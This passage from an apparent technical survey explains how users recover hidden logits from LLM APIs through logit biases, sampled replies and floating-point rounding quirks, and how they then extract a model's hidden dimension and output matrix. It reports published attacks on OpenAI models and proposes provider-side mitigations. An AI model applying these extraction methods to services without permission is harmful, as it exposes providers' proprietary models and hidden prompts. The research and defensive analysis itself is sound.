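For example, suppose the user raises "time" by 20 and "midnight" by 21 at T = 1. The chance of drawing "midnight" is σ(−1.5 + 1), or 37.8%, so it should appear about 151 times in 400 draws. If it appears 160 times, f is 0.4 and the estimate is −0.405 − 1 = −1.405, about 0.1 above the true value of −1.5.

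Raising the logits of both tokens far above the rest only saves queries. Other tokens don't affect the ratio between the probabilities of i and j, so the user could let them be sampled and ignore those draws. If token i never appears, the formula gives minus infinity, which only means that its bias was too small for the number of draws.

A random draw is equivalent to a greedy comparison with noise added to the scores. If u is a random number between 0 and 1, adding T × log(u / (1 − u)) to the difference between the two biased scores gives a positive result with probability exactly p. This noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8T, and the user sees which token was chosen but not the noise. At T = 1, measuring a gap to within 0.1 requires averaging out noise about 18 times that size.

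### The one-half rule

Some biases make each draw more informative than others. Over n draws, the fraction f varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. The slope of p with respect to the gap is p(1 − p)/T, so a small error in f becomes an error T / (p(1 − p)) times as large in the estimated gap. The variance of the estimate is therefore approximately

p(1 − p)/n × (T / (p(1 − p)))² = T² / (n × p(1 − p))

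Each draw adds p(1 − p)/T² to the reciprocal of this variance. Statisticians call that amount the Fisher information in one draw. (It measures precision, and its units are not the bits used in earlier sections.)

Since p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², the information is greatest when p is one half. The best bias difference therefore cancels the gap:

b_i − b_j = −(z_i − z_j)

The user doesn't know the gap, but can set the biases using the current estimate and update them as the estimate improves. The table shows how many draws give a standard error of 0.1 at T = 1, depending on how far the bias difference is from its ideal value.

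| Error in the bias difference | Probability of the less likely token | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 27% | 509 |
| 2 | 12% | 952 |
| 4.6 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 2.2 million |

A rough estimate of the gap is good enough. An error of 1 increases the number of draws needed by only 27%, and 25 draws at a probability near one half give the gap with a standard error of about 0.4.

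### Draws compared with greedy replies

Ten greedy comparisons are enough to locate a gap to within 0.05 over a range of 100, but after 400 random draws at the best possible bias, the error still exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time. The difference grows as the user seeks more precision, because halving the error takes one more greedy comparison but four times as many draws. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes 40,000 draws. Measuring 100,000 gaps to a standard error of 0.1 takes 40 million draws, even if the user starts with good biases.

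Finding good biases adds little to this total. When the two biased scores are 10 apart, the lower-scoring token appears only about once in 22,000 draws, so one draw is nearly as reliable as a greedy reply. The user can bisect with a few draws per step until both tokens start to appear, and then average over repeated draws.

Batches help less than they do with greedy decoding. If the user raises N tokens along with the reference token, the variance of one estimated gap is approximately

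(T²/n) × (1/p_i + 1/p_0)

If all N + 1 tokens are equally likely, a large batch needs about 200 draws per gap for a standard error of 0.1 at T = 1. The reference token is part of every comparison, so it should appear more often than the others. The number of draws is lowest when the reference token's probability is 1/(1 + √N). For N = 300, that probability is 5.5%, and each gap takes 112 draws. Larger batches need fewer draws per gap, but never fewer than 100, compared with 400 when gaps are measured one at a time.

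### Lower temperatures and the order of operations

The number of draws is proportional to T², so the 400 draws at T = 1 become 1,600 at T = 2 and 100 at T = 0.5. At T = 0.1 the formula gives four, which is too few for the approximation to be reliable.

Lower temperatures also narrow the range of biases that produce a useful mixture of replies. The probability p rises from 10% to 90% as the bias changes by 4.4T, which is only 0.44 at T = 0.1. Outside that range, almost every draw returns the higher-scoring token, and the user learns little from repeating the query. If the bias difference is off by 0.5, the information per draw rises from 0.24 at T = 1 to 1.75 at T = 0.2, then falls to 0.02 at T = 0.05. At low temperatures the user should therefore move the bias after a run of identical replies, as in bisection, and start averaging only once the replies vary.

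The formulas so far assume that the interface adds the bias before dividing by the temperature. If it divides first, the probability becomes

p = σ((z_i − z_j) / T + b_i − b_j)

and the estimate becomes T × (log(f / (1 − f)) − (b_i − b_j)). For a given p, each draw is equally informative under either order, but the same bias has a different effect. With T = 0.5 and a bias difference of 1 in favour of "midnight", it beats "time" in 26.9% of draws if the interface adds the bias first and in 11.9% if it divides first. Assuming the wrong order shifts the estimate by (1 − T) times the bias difference, here from −1.5 to −2 if the interface actually divides first.

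The order also affects which gaps the user can close. When the interface divides first, a bias of B on one token cancels a gap of T × B. With B = 100, that is 50 at T = 0.5 and 1 at T = 0.01. The user can find out the order by increasing the bias difference by 1. The log-odds rise by 1/T if the interface adds the bias first and by 1 if it divides first. At T = 1 the two orders give the same result.

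Some interfaces also use nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a cutoff. If the cutoff is 90% and two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the interface always returns the first, so its frequency can't be used to estimate the gap between their logits. Choosing a bias that brings both probabilities close to one half avoids this problem too.

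### Random thresholds that the user knows

The noise in a random draw makes the logits harder to recover because the user can't see it. A user with access to greedy decoding can instead choose a random bias and record it. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons made this way to check whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 70% of the statements given a 70% probability are true.

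They ask a model whether a statement is true and have it answer A or B. If z₊ is the logit of the letter that stands for "true" and z₋ that of the other letter, the hidden probability is

S = σ(z₊ − z₋)

To compare S with a threshold t, they add 50 to the logits of both letters, so that no other token can be chosen, and subtract log(t / (1 − t)) from the logit of the letter for "true". Apart from ties, greedy decoding then returns the letter for "true" exactly when S is at least t. They assign the letters at random for each question because models can give one letter a higher probability regardless of its meaning. Swapping the letters changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 4 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 23 for Mistral 7B.

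Plaud and colleagues checked the method with 1,000 greedy queries on each of four open models, at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Every reply was A or B and agreed with the hidden score difference. For the larger experiments, they calculated the replies from stored scores instead of running the models again, so those results don't include any errors that greedy replies might contain in practice.

If t is uniformly random, the model returns the letter for "true" with probability S, the same as in a random draw at T = 1. The difference is that the user also knows t. This makes it possible to estimate the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, with one query per statement. For a true statement, the user records 2(1 − t) if S is below t and 0 otherwise. The average over all values of t is

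∫ from S to 1 of 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − S)²

which is that statement's contribution to the Brier score. A single recorded value says little about S, but the errors average out over many statements. Across the four models and two sets of questions, the typical error in the estimated Brier score was below 0.007.

To estimate calibration error, the user gives different groups of statements different thresholds. The user then compares groups with neighbouring thresholds to estimate how many probabilities lie between the two thresholds and how often those statements are true. The next table compares this method with random draws at T = 1 and with bisection. It averages the root-mean-square errors that Plaud and colleagues report for the eight combinations of model and question set. The calibration errors being estimated ranged from 0.060 to 0.346.

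| Method | 1 query per statement | 4 queries | 8 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.188 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| Bisection | 0.161 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| One known threshold | 0.018 | not applicable | not applicable |

One query with a known threshold is about as accurate as eight random draws. Bisection becomes more accurate by the fourth query, but it also recovers each statement's score, which isn't needed to measure calibration. Known thresholds work as well for temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence by multiplying all the log-odds by one number. With 1,024 questions for fitting, one known-threshold query per example achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with the true probabilities, while bisection needed five or six queries per example.

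Random draws did unusually well on Qwen 2.5 7B. On one set of questions, a single draw per statement gave an error of 0.030, compared with 0.305 for Llama 3.1 8B. Plaud and colleagues attribute this partly to Qwen's probabilities, most of which are close to 0 or 1. A frequency estimates such probabilities precisely but estimates the logit gap poorly. The one-half rule therefore applies to users who want logit gaps, and a user who only needs probabilities may do well without any bias.

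### Sampling without biases

*Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting with n items that have hidden positive weights, which the user can't bias. In each query, the user chooses a set of items and receives one of them, drawn with probability proportional to its weight. For tokens at T = 1, the weight is exp(z_i). A query on two items is like adding the same bias to two tokens to raise them above the rest, so the user can't bring the pair's unequal probabilities closer to one half.

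Without a bias, measuring a gap of −10 with a standard error of 0.1 takes 2.2 million draws. If there are other items at −2, −4, −6 and −8, the user can instead measure five gaps of −2 and add them up. Each gap needs about 4,800 draws to keep the standard error of the total at 0.1, so all five take about 24,000 draws.

Chierichetti and colleagues develop this idea into an algorithm for the whole set. The algorithm first sorts the items approximately and groups those with similar weights. It then compares each item with the item at the centre of its group and links the centres in a branching structure. Errors build up along a chain of comparisons, so the algorithm keeps the paths short between items whose ratio matters. When one item far outweighs another and everything lighter, the algorithm treats the heavier one as infinitely heavier instead of measuring their ratio.

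The algorithm can take that shortcut because its guarantee concerns probabilities. With high probability, it learns weights that predict the draw probabilities for every possible set of items at once, with absolute errors that sum to at most ε in each set. Gaps of −100 and −1,000 both make the lighter item of a pair practically impossible to draw, so the algorithm doesn't need to distinguish them. Recovering the logits themselves would still require biases to measure such gaps.

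The number of queries grows in proportion to n log n / ε². For a stricter version, which limits relative errors except on items with a total probability of at most ε, it grows in proportion to n log n / ε³. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on either growth rate, even if it queries larger sets. If all the queries were chosen in advance, the number would grow at least as fast as n² log n / ε², so using earlier replies to choose later queries reduces the number needed here too.

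These results are theoretical, without experiments or exact query counts. For 100,000 items and ε = 0.1, n log n / ε² is about 115 million, but the actual number of queries also depends on a constant factor that the growth rate leaves out.

### Sampling whole sequences

Random draws are at a greater disadvantage when the user needs the probability of a whole sequence of tokens, which is the product of many token probabilities. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures this disadvantage for a user who wants to know how much two models' outputs differ. The total variation distance is half the sum, over all possible sequences, of the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical models to 1 for models that never produce the same sequence.

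With logit access, as Price and colleagues define it, one query returns the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. With sample access, a query returns one random token, and the user can't add biases. The researchers treat that token as an extremely noisy estimate of the distribution, in which the drawn token has a probability of 1 and every other token has a probability of 0. The estimate is correct on average, but the user has to average many of them at each position.

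They compared logit access and sample access on a synthetic pair of models that produce sequences of 128 binary tokens, where the true distance between the models is 0.388. With the same estimator, sample access needed roughly 600 times more queries than logit access to reach a root-mean-square error of 0.05. This ratio grows as the target error shrinks. In their fitted curves, the error falls with the number of queries to the power −0.50 for logit access and −0.32 for sample access, so halving the error would take four times as many queries with logit access and almost nine times as many with sample access.

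Their theoretical bounds also favor logit access over sample access. For sequences of n tokens with at most K possible tokens at each step, reaching an error of ε with logit access takes a number of queries proportional to n/ε². Their algorithm for sample access takes about n²K/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that sample access needs at least about nK/ε² queries, so the dependence on K is unavoidable, but they leave open whether the extra factor of n is also unavoidable.

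Price and colleagues found an even larger disadvantage to random sampling when they compared two programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, with the same small Qwen model. For sequences of 500 tokens, the log-probabilities gave a distance of 0.586, while an estimate from random draws gave only 0.16, even with 250,000 draws per sequence, or 500 per position. Rare tokens caused much of the difficulty. In a typical sequence, the least likely token had a probability of about 0.0008, so 500 draws at its position would usually miss it.

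Biases could reduce the number of draws needed to measure unlikely tokens. Measuring the log-odds of a token with probability 0.0008 to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 125,000 draws without a bias, but only 400 with a bias of about 7.1, which raises the token's probability to one half. The user would need a separate set of draws for each token in the sequence, or 200,000 draws for 500 tokens, plus those needed to find the right biases.

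## Rounding, ties and changing scores

The comparisons so far assume the interface's arithmetic is exact. Real services store scores with a limited number of binary digits, round the result when they add a bias, and may compute slightly different logits when a user repeats a query. These effects limit how precisely a user can measure a gap, but Chen and Gong found that rounding also reveals the common shift.

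### How rounding reveals the common shift

Neighbouring float32 values are 2^−19 (about 0.000002) apart between 16 and 32, and twice as far apart between 32 and 64. A bias that raises a score past 32 therefore causes it to be rounded more coarsely. Adding the same constant to every score can change whether a given bias raises a score past 32.

Chen and Gong give an example with two tokens, whose logits are 30 and 28 in one case and 29.875 and 27.875 in the other. The second logit is 2 lower than the first in both cases, so the softmax probabilities are identical. The user adds a bias of 2 to the first token and 4 + 3 × 2^−21 to the second. In exact arithmetic, the second token would win by 3 × 2^−21 in both cases.

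| | Logits 30 and 28 | Logits 29.875 and 27.875 |
|---|---|---|
| First token after its bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token, exact sum | 32 + 3 × 2^−21 | 31.875 + 3 × 2^−21 |
| Distance to the next float32 value | 8 × 2^−21 | 4 × 2^−21 |
| Second token after rounding | 32 | 31.875 + 4 × 2^−21 |
| Result | tie | second token wins |

With the higher logits, the second token's lead is three eighths of a float32 step, so it rounds to zero and the tokens tie. With the lower logits, the same lead is three quarters of a step, so it rounds up to a full step and the second token wins. If the interface gives ties to the first token, the query returns different tokens in the two cases. If it gives ties to the second, the query returns the second token both times, and the user needs a different query to tell the cases apart.

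### Recovering two original logits

Chen and Gong's 52-query procedure uses this effect to recover two original logits. The first query has no bias and returns the reference token, token 0. The second lowers token 0's logit so that the model returns a different token, token 1. The user then needs to find z_0 and the distance g = z_0 − z_1.

Suppose both logits lie between 16 and 32, and let Δ be the float32 step in that range, 2^−19. To find the gap g, the user biases token 1 alone by multiples of Δ and uses bisection to find the smallest multiple that makes it win. The range contains 2^23 multiples, so this takes 23 queries. If the smallest winning bias is jΔ, then either token 1 wins ties and g is jΔ, or token 0 wins ties and g is (j − 1)Δ.

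Three more queries determine the tie order. The user assumes that g is jΔ and sets biases that would make the two scores equal at three neighbouring positions, starting at or above 32. If the assumption is right, all three queries produce ties and return token 1. If it is wrong, token 1 is ahead by Δ before rounding, and the spacing above 32 makes at least one of the queries return token 0.

To find z_0 itself, the user guesses a value p. Adding 32 − p to token 0 and 32 − p + g to token 1 gives both tokens the same score, 32 + (z_0 − p). The user then adds Δ to the bias of whichever token loses ties. If the guess is too high, both scores are below 32, where float32 can represent the added Δ, so the token that received it wins. If the guess is correct or too low, the scores are at or above 32, where Δ is half the gap between adjacent float32 values. A sum halfway between two float32 values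 rounds to the one whose last binary digit is 0, which produces the following pattern.

| z_0 − p | Score without the extra Δ, rounded | Score with the extra Δ, rounded | Token with the extra Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | loses the tie |
| Δ | 32 | 32 + 2Δ | wins |
| 2Δ | 32 + 2Δ | 32 + 4Δ | wins |
| 3Δ | 32 + 4Δ | 32 + 4Δ | loses the tie |
| 4Δ | 32 + 4Δ | 32 + 4Δ | loses the tie |

The replies repeat every four steps, so a single win doesn't show that the guess was too high. The user needs at most three queries to find where z_0 falls in this cycle, and then tries only guesses that differ from z_0 by a multiple of 4Δ. For those guesses, the token with the extra Δ wins if the guess is too high and loses otherwise, so the user can bisect again. At most 2^21 guesses remain, so this last stage takes 21 queries.

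The total is 23 + 3 + 3 + 21 = 50 queries, plus the two that choose the tokens. Subtracting g from z_0 gives the logit of token 1. Negative logits need at most 47 queries after the tokens are chosen. Chen and Gong also prove that any method whose queries have two possible replies needs at least 46 queries in the worst case to find both logits and the tie order.

The guarantee requires that the logits stay the same between queries, and that the interface convert each bias to float32 separately and add it with one correctly rounded addition. The tie order must be fixed, although the user doesn't need to know it. The user must also know a range that contains both logits and is close enough to a power of two that the permitted biases can move both logits past it.

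The shift can be impossible to find if the allowed biases can't move the winning score across a power of two. Chen and Gong prove this for logits stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, when the highest logit is an even number from 360 to 410 and biases are limited to between -100 and 100. Every winning score then stays between 256 and 512, where the float32 spacing is constant, so lowering all the logits by 2 doesn't change the reply to any query.

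### Results on open models

Chen and Gong tested the procedure on 11 open models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters, using 64 inputs for each. They chose each model's logit range from its logits for eight other inputs, which an outside user couldn't see. The procedure recovered both logits and the tie order for all 504 of the 704 inputs whose logits were in the chosen range. For the other 200, it gave 103 wrong answers and no answer for 97. The wrong answers often had the right gap between the two logits but shifted both towards the edge of the range.

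They then searched 34 ranges on stored logits and rejected any answer that contradicted an earlier reply. If a pair of tokens gave no acceptable answer, the program suppressed the reference token and started again with a new pair, up to eight times. This adaptive search recovered 632 of the 704 inputs without accepting a wrong answer. The remaining 72 all came from two models whose logits were too far from a suitable power of two. Raising the bias limit from 100 to 256 for one model and to 160 for the other recovered those too.

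Searching many ranges takes many calls. On GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, the full search recovered all 64 inputs but averaged 2,428 calls for each. For Qwen3-0.6B, Chen and Gong used a shorter search that covered only the ranges 8 to 16 and 16 to 32. They ran it through vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, another program for running language models, with 128 inputs on each. It succeeded in all 384 runs and averaged 118.5 calls, with a maximum of 312.

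The researchers set aside the inputs for half of the 384 runs before fixing the procedure, so they didn't tune it to those inputs. However, all the models are small, and the researchers controlled the servers. They haven't measured how many commercial services meet the assumptions, and they haven't yet released their code and records.

### Coarser formats and how to detect them

Many services compute logits in bfloat16, whose steps are 65,536 times as large as those of float32. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart. Coarser logits make the common shift easier to find if the interface still adds the biases in float32. The gap between two logits in this range can take only 128 values, so bisection finds it in seven queries. One query with a bias halfway between two steps determines the tie order. Seven more queries find z_0, for a total of 15 instead of 50. When Chen and Gong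 gave the program this information, it needed 11 to 15 queries on the inputs it could recover, compared with 46 to 50 without it.

Coarser biases can have the opposite effect. In the example with logits 30 and 28, the bias that distinguished the two cases needed 24 binary digits. If the interface accepts only biases that bfloat16 can represent, no pair of biases between −100 and 100 distinguishes them. Restricting the biases doesn't always make such cases indistinguishable, because very large logits can lose digits even when the biases are whole numbers.

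A user who can also read log-probabilities can work out which format the logits use. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that every log-probability in a reply equals a logit minus the same normalizing constant, w. The interface returns log-probabilities in float32, so they don't look like bfloat16 numbers. But if the logits were bfloat16, adding the correct w to all 20 log-probabilities recovers bfloat16 values.

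The search for w is short because the first log-probability plus w must equal one of bfloat16's 65,536 possible values, which leaves at most that many candidates. The program then eliminates any candidate that, when added to one of the other 19 log-probabilities, gives a value the format can't represent. It tries the coarsest format first and stops when a candidate remains. It allows an error of 0.00001 because storing the log-probabilities in float32 also rounds them.

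The researchers' web article, *precision extraction* (2026), gives an example with w ≈ 3.137399. The first three log-probabilities are −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806, and adding w gives the bfloat16 values 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375.

The user can tell that the logits are bfloat16 without knowing their common shift, w. In this example, increasing w by 1/64 also gives bfloat16 values for all five log-probabilities listed in the article, so they don't determine w exactly.

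Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used float32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used bfloat16. Gemini 2.0 appeared to use float32. Across 100 prompts per model, at least 97% of the results agreed, but the researchers couldn't check them against the providers' records. In tests with known formats, the method mistook one 8-bit format for a different one 11% of the time. A float32 result is weaker evidence than a bfloat16 result because a service might, for example, scale bfloat16 logits in float32 before the softmax. This removes the coarse spacing between values, so the method identifies the logits as float32. The method doesn't work at all if the service adds random noise to the returned log-probabilities.

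### Subtracting the maximum before adding biases

Chen and Gong propose that a service hide the common shift by subtracting the highest logit from all the logits before it adds any bias. The top token then always has a logit of 0 before biasing. In the earlier example, both pairs of logits become 0 and −2. The two biases raise them to 2 and 2 + 3 × 2^−21, which float32 can represent exactly, so the second token is the top token both times.

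Many softmax programs already subtract the maximum logit to prevent overflow, but if they do so after adding the biases, the shift has already affected the rounding. Chen and Gong tested both orders on stored logits from two models, which they shifted by up to 0.25 in either direction. They made 38,968 comparisons between shifted versions of the same logits, using biases from the recovery procedure. Without subtracting the maximum, 2,578 comparisons gave different winners. Subtracting it before adding the biases reduced this to zero, while subtracting it afterwards left all 2,578.

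The fix had almost no effect on ordinary use. Chen and Gong applied 9,216 random sets of biases to 96 logit vectors, and the greedy winner never changed. They also tried 3,168 biases within about two float32 steps of the value that would make the top two tokens tie. The fix changed the winner in 369 of these cases, and in all of them the two tokens had been tied after rounding until the fix separated them.

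A provider would need to be careful when combining this fix with other controls. Repetition penalties, which make a model less likely to reuse a token, can depend on the actual size of a logit, so subtracting the maximum before the penalty instead of after it could change the penalty's effect. The subtraction also leaves the gaps essentially unchanged, so all the token-only methods for measuring them would still work.

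### Scores that change between queries

A user who repeats a greedy query may get a different token even if the model hasn't changed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) traces this mainly to the other requests the server is processing. A server combines requests into batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because of rounding, that order can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 on a computer, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. The same batch always gives the same result, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

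He sent one prompt to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens" and eight with "New York City". When he used versions of the calculations whose order of addition didn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. These versions were slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, they took 42 to 55 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

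The size of the changes depends heavily on the number format. Chen and Gong ran two small models in float32 with batches of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The logits changed with batch size by up to five float32 steps, which is about 0.000005 for a logit between 8 and 16. That is too small to matter to a user who wants gaps to within 0.01, but for exact recovery each batch size has its own correct answer. Their procedure succeeded on all 16 inputs at batch sizes of 1 and 4, but for 15 of them the recovered logits differed between the two sizes.

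In bfloat16 the changes are much larger. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows two runs that diverged because "know" and "have" swapped ranks. Their probabilities were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other. The difference between their logits, which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, therefore fell from 0.125 to almost zero, a change of one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

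In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) measured how often such changes affect Qwen3-0.6B in bfloat16. Running four prompts together instead of one at a time changed 69% of the 128-token outputs, while rerunning them one at a time changed none. They also tested padding and speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by checking several guessed tokens at once. In all three tests, the top two logits were at most 0.375 apart where the outputs first diverged.

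Exact ties account for many of these changes. *FACT* (2026) reports that speculative and ordinary decoding in bfloat16 disagreed at 128 of 12,800 positions. About 92% of the disagreements occurred at an exact tie, and the rest within two bfloat16 steps of a tie. In float32, the two methods agreed at all 52,224 positions. Changing the number format has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in bfloat16 and in float16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. Between 49% and 100% of outputs differed, depending on the model and task. In one set of 59 differing outputs, 30 diverged at an exact bfloat16 tie.

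Changing scores are a problem for token-only recovery because bisection brings two scores closer together until they nearly tie. If the gap never moves by more than ε from its usual value, a reply can be wrong only when the tested value is within ε of that usual value, so even after a wrong reply, the final interval ends within ε of the correct value. If ε is 0.375, there is little point in bisecting to 0.01. In a batch of tokens, changing scores can also produce negative loops in the shortest-path calculation.

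Commercial interfaces show the same instability. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, and the log-probability of each token fluctuated around an average. The log-probability methods can reduce this error by averaging over several replies.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more than those near 0 or 1. Equally unstable logits would produce the same pattern, because a small change in log-odds, such as one from a bias, moves a probability near one half much more than one near 0 or 1. The finding therefore doesn't mean that tokens with mid-range probabilities have less stable logits.

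### Repeating queries when answers are unreliable

If the logits stay fixed but some replies are wrong, the user can repeat each query. Chen and Gong simulated wrong replies by reversing 10% of the replies at random in the 504 cases that their procedure had recovered. They ran each case five times, for 2,520 attempts in total.

| Rule for each comparison | Exact recoveries | Average replies per attempt |
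|---|---|---|
| Accept a single reply | 17 of 2,520 | 47.8 |
| Majority of nine replies | 2,411 | 437.4 |
| Sequential likelihood-ratio test | 2,502 | 242.7 |
| Confidence intervals | 2,520 | 2,944.2 |

Relying on single replies fails because one mistake can ruin the whole search. If each reply has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all 48 are correct is 0.9^48, or 0.6%, which is close to the success rate in the table (17 successes).

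The sequential likelihood-ratio test repeats a query until one token has appeared four more times than the other. Easy comparisons end after four replies, and the average is about five. If 10% of replies are wrong, the wrong token gets four ahead first in only about one in 6,600 comparisons. The test makes fewer mistakes than a vote over nine replies and needs little more than half as many.

The user needs an upper limit on the error rate to set the required lead. Without one, the user can repeat the query until the confidence interval for a token's winning rate no longer includes one half. This method succeeded in every case, but it took 12 times as many replies as the likelihood-ratio test.

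Ties need a different rule if the interface breaks them at random. Each tied token then wins half the time, so repeating the comparison never produces a reliable majority. The confidence-interval rule left all 2,520 cases unresolved. Chen and Gong instead counted a comparison as a win for token 1 only if it won 13 times in a row. When the tokens are tied, this happens only once in 8,192 comparisons, so the rule almost always gives ties to token 0. It recovered both logits in 2,516 cases, with an average of 632 replies.

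The simulated errors were independent and equally likely in every comparison. Errors from changing batch sizes instead occur near ties, and repeated queries may share the same error if the server's load stays the same. A user could then receive the same wrong answer many times and become confident in it. If the logits themselves keep changing, repeating queries can't identify one correct set unless the user knows something about the changes, such as that they average to zero.

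## What recovered logits reveal and how providers limit access

The logits for one prompt show only what the model might write next. With logits for many prompts, a user can work out the model's hidden dimension and most of its output matrix, and sometimes identify the model or reconstruct a prompt the operator has hidden. Providers have responded by restricting biases and log-probabilities, which usually makes their APIs somewhat less useful to ordinary users.

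### Why many prompts reveal the hidden dimension

The output matrix has h columns, one for each number in the hidden vector. The logits for any prompt are a sum of those columns, weighted by the numbers in the hidden vector. A user who has collected h sets of logits, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, can therefore write the logits for any other prompt as a weighted sum of those h sets.

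Suppose the toy model has h = 2. The table shows the gaps for three prompts, each with "time" as the reference token.

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| midnight | −1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| hill | −3 | −1 | −2.5 |
| spoon | −6 | −3 | −4.5 |

The third column equals the first minus half the second. For "spoon", that is −6 + 1.5 = −4.5. A fourth prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, so the user can conclude that h is 2 without seeing the output matrix.

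In a real model the top token differs between prompts, so the user has to give all the columns a common zero point. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* does this by subtracting each column's average log-probability from its entries. Without this step, the shift shared by all entries in a column could add one dimension to the count.

Rounding errors also mean that no measured column is exactly a combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and gives each pattern a size, called its singular value. With exact arithmetic, only h singular values would be above zero, but rounding makes the rest tiny instead of zero, so they estimate h by counting the singular values before the sharpest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, the number of large singular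 values grew with the number of prompts, then stopped at 2,048.

Carlini and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension to within one of its true value for five of the six open models they tried. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768. When they examined that model's hidden vectors directly, they found only 757 distinct directions at its default precision. All 768 appeared in 64-bit arithmetic, but the last dozen or so were very weak. So the method measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be slightly fewer than it has.

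Finding h doesn't require the whole vocabulary. Logits for slightly more than h tokens, on slightly more than h prompts, are enough.

### Recovering the output matrix

The same decomposition gives the output matrix, with one ambiguity. Let Q be the table of logits with a column for each prompt, W the output matrix and H the table of hidden vectors, so that Q = WH. The decomposition writes Q as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and it follows that

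UΣ = WG

for some unknown invertible matrix G with h rows and h columns. The user recovers a version of W in which every row has gone through the same transformation.

More queries don't completely remove this ambiguity. A model with a rotated hidden space and an output matrix that undoes the rotation would produce identical logits, and Carlini and colleagues prove that standard transformer designs always leave some freedom of this kind. They also describe a way to narrow G down to a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The model normalizes its hidden vectors just before the last layer, which places them on a sphere, and the output matrix turns that sphere into an ellipsoid that the user can fit. The fitting time grows as h to the sixth power, and they demonstrated the method only on a model with 14 million parameters.

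With the G that brought each recovered matrix closest to the true one, the root-mean-square error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 for the six open models. A randomly initialized matrix would have an error of about 0.02.

### The 2024 results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues then applied the method to five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output matrix |
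|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the complete matrices of ada and babbage for less than $20 in total. They estimated the cost of extracting the other three matrices but did not extract them. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

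All these results relied on log-probabilities. The researchers used the reference-token method and did not try the token-only methods on a production model.

The logits also reveal whether a model normalizes with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of its input, or RMSNorm, which doesn't. If the user subtracts the average logit vector from each logit vector, the number of dimensions the vectors span falls by one for a LayerNorm model and stays the same for an RMSNorm model. It fell for both ada and babbage, which suggests that they use LayerNorm.

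*Logits of API-Protected LLMs* reports an independent attempt to find the hidden dimension of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. From nearly 6,000 prompts, its authors found a drop in the singular values between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted replies could have added several hundred false dimensions. The guess is reasonable but uncertain, since babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions, which isn't a power of two, and the observed range contains 4,608, which is nine times 512. The further inference that the model had around 7 billion active parameters is even weaker, because it depends on both that guess and a typical ratio of width to size.

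### The cost with the top token alone

An interface that returns only the top token makes the same calculation possible at a higher price. For a model with h = 2,048, finding the dimension takes about 2,048 logits on each of 2,048 prompts. At the best measured rate of 3.7 queries per logit, this comes to

2,048 × 2,048 × 3.7 ≈ 15.5 million queries

compared with about 1 million for the reference-token method. This pays for the hidden dimension only. The output matrix requires every token in the vocabulary, and with 100,000 tokens the total rises to about 760 million queries. Both figures assume that replies are always correct, which a service with changing scores would not provide.

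Chen and Gong extracted a complete output matrix using only the token identities their server returned, but from a far smaller model. The model, TinyStories-260K, has 260,000 parameters, a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, and they ran it in float32. Their procedure found the correct dimension with each of three separate sets of 96, 192 and 96 random prompts. It also succeeded with 72 prompts but failed with 64 or fewer.

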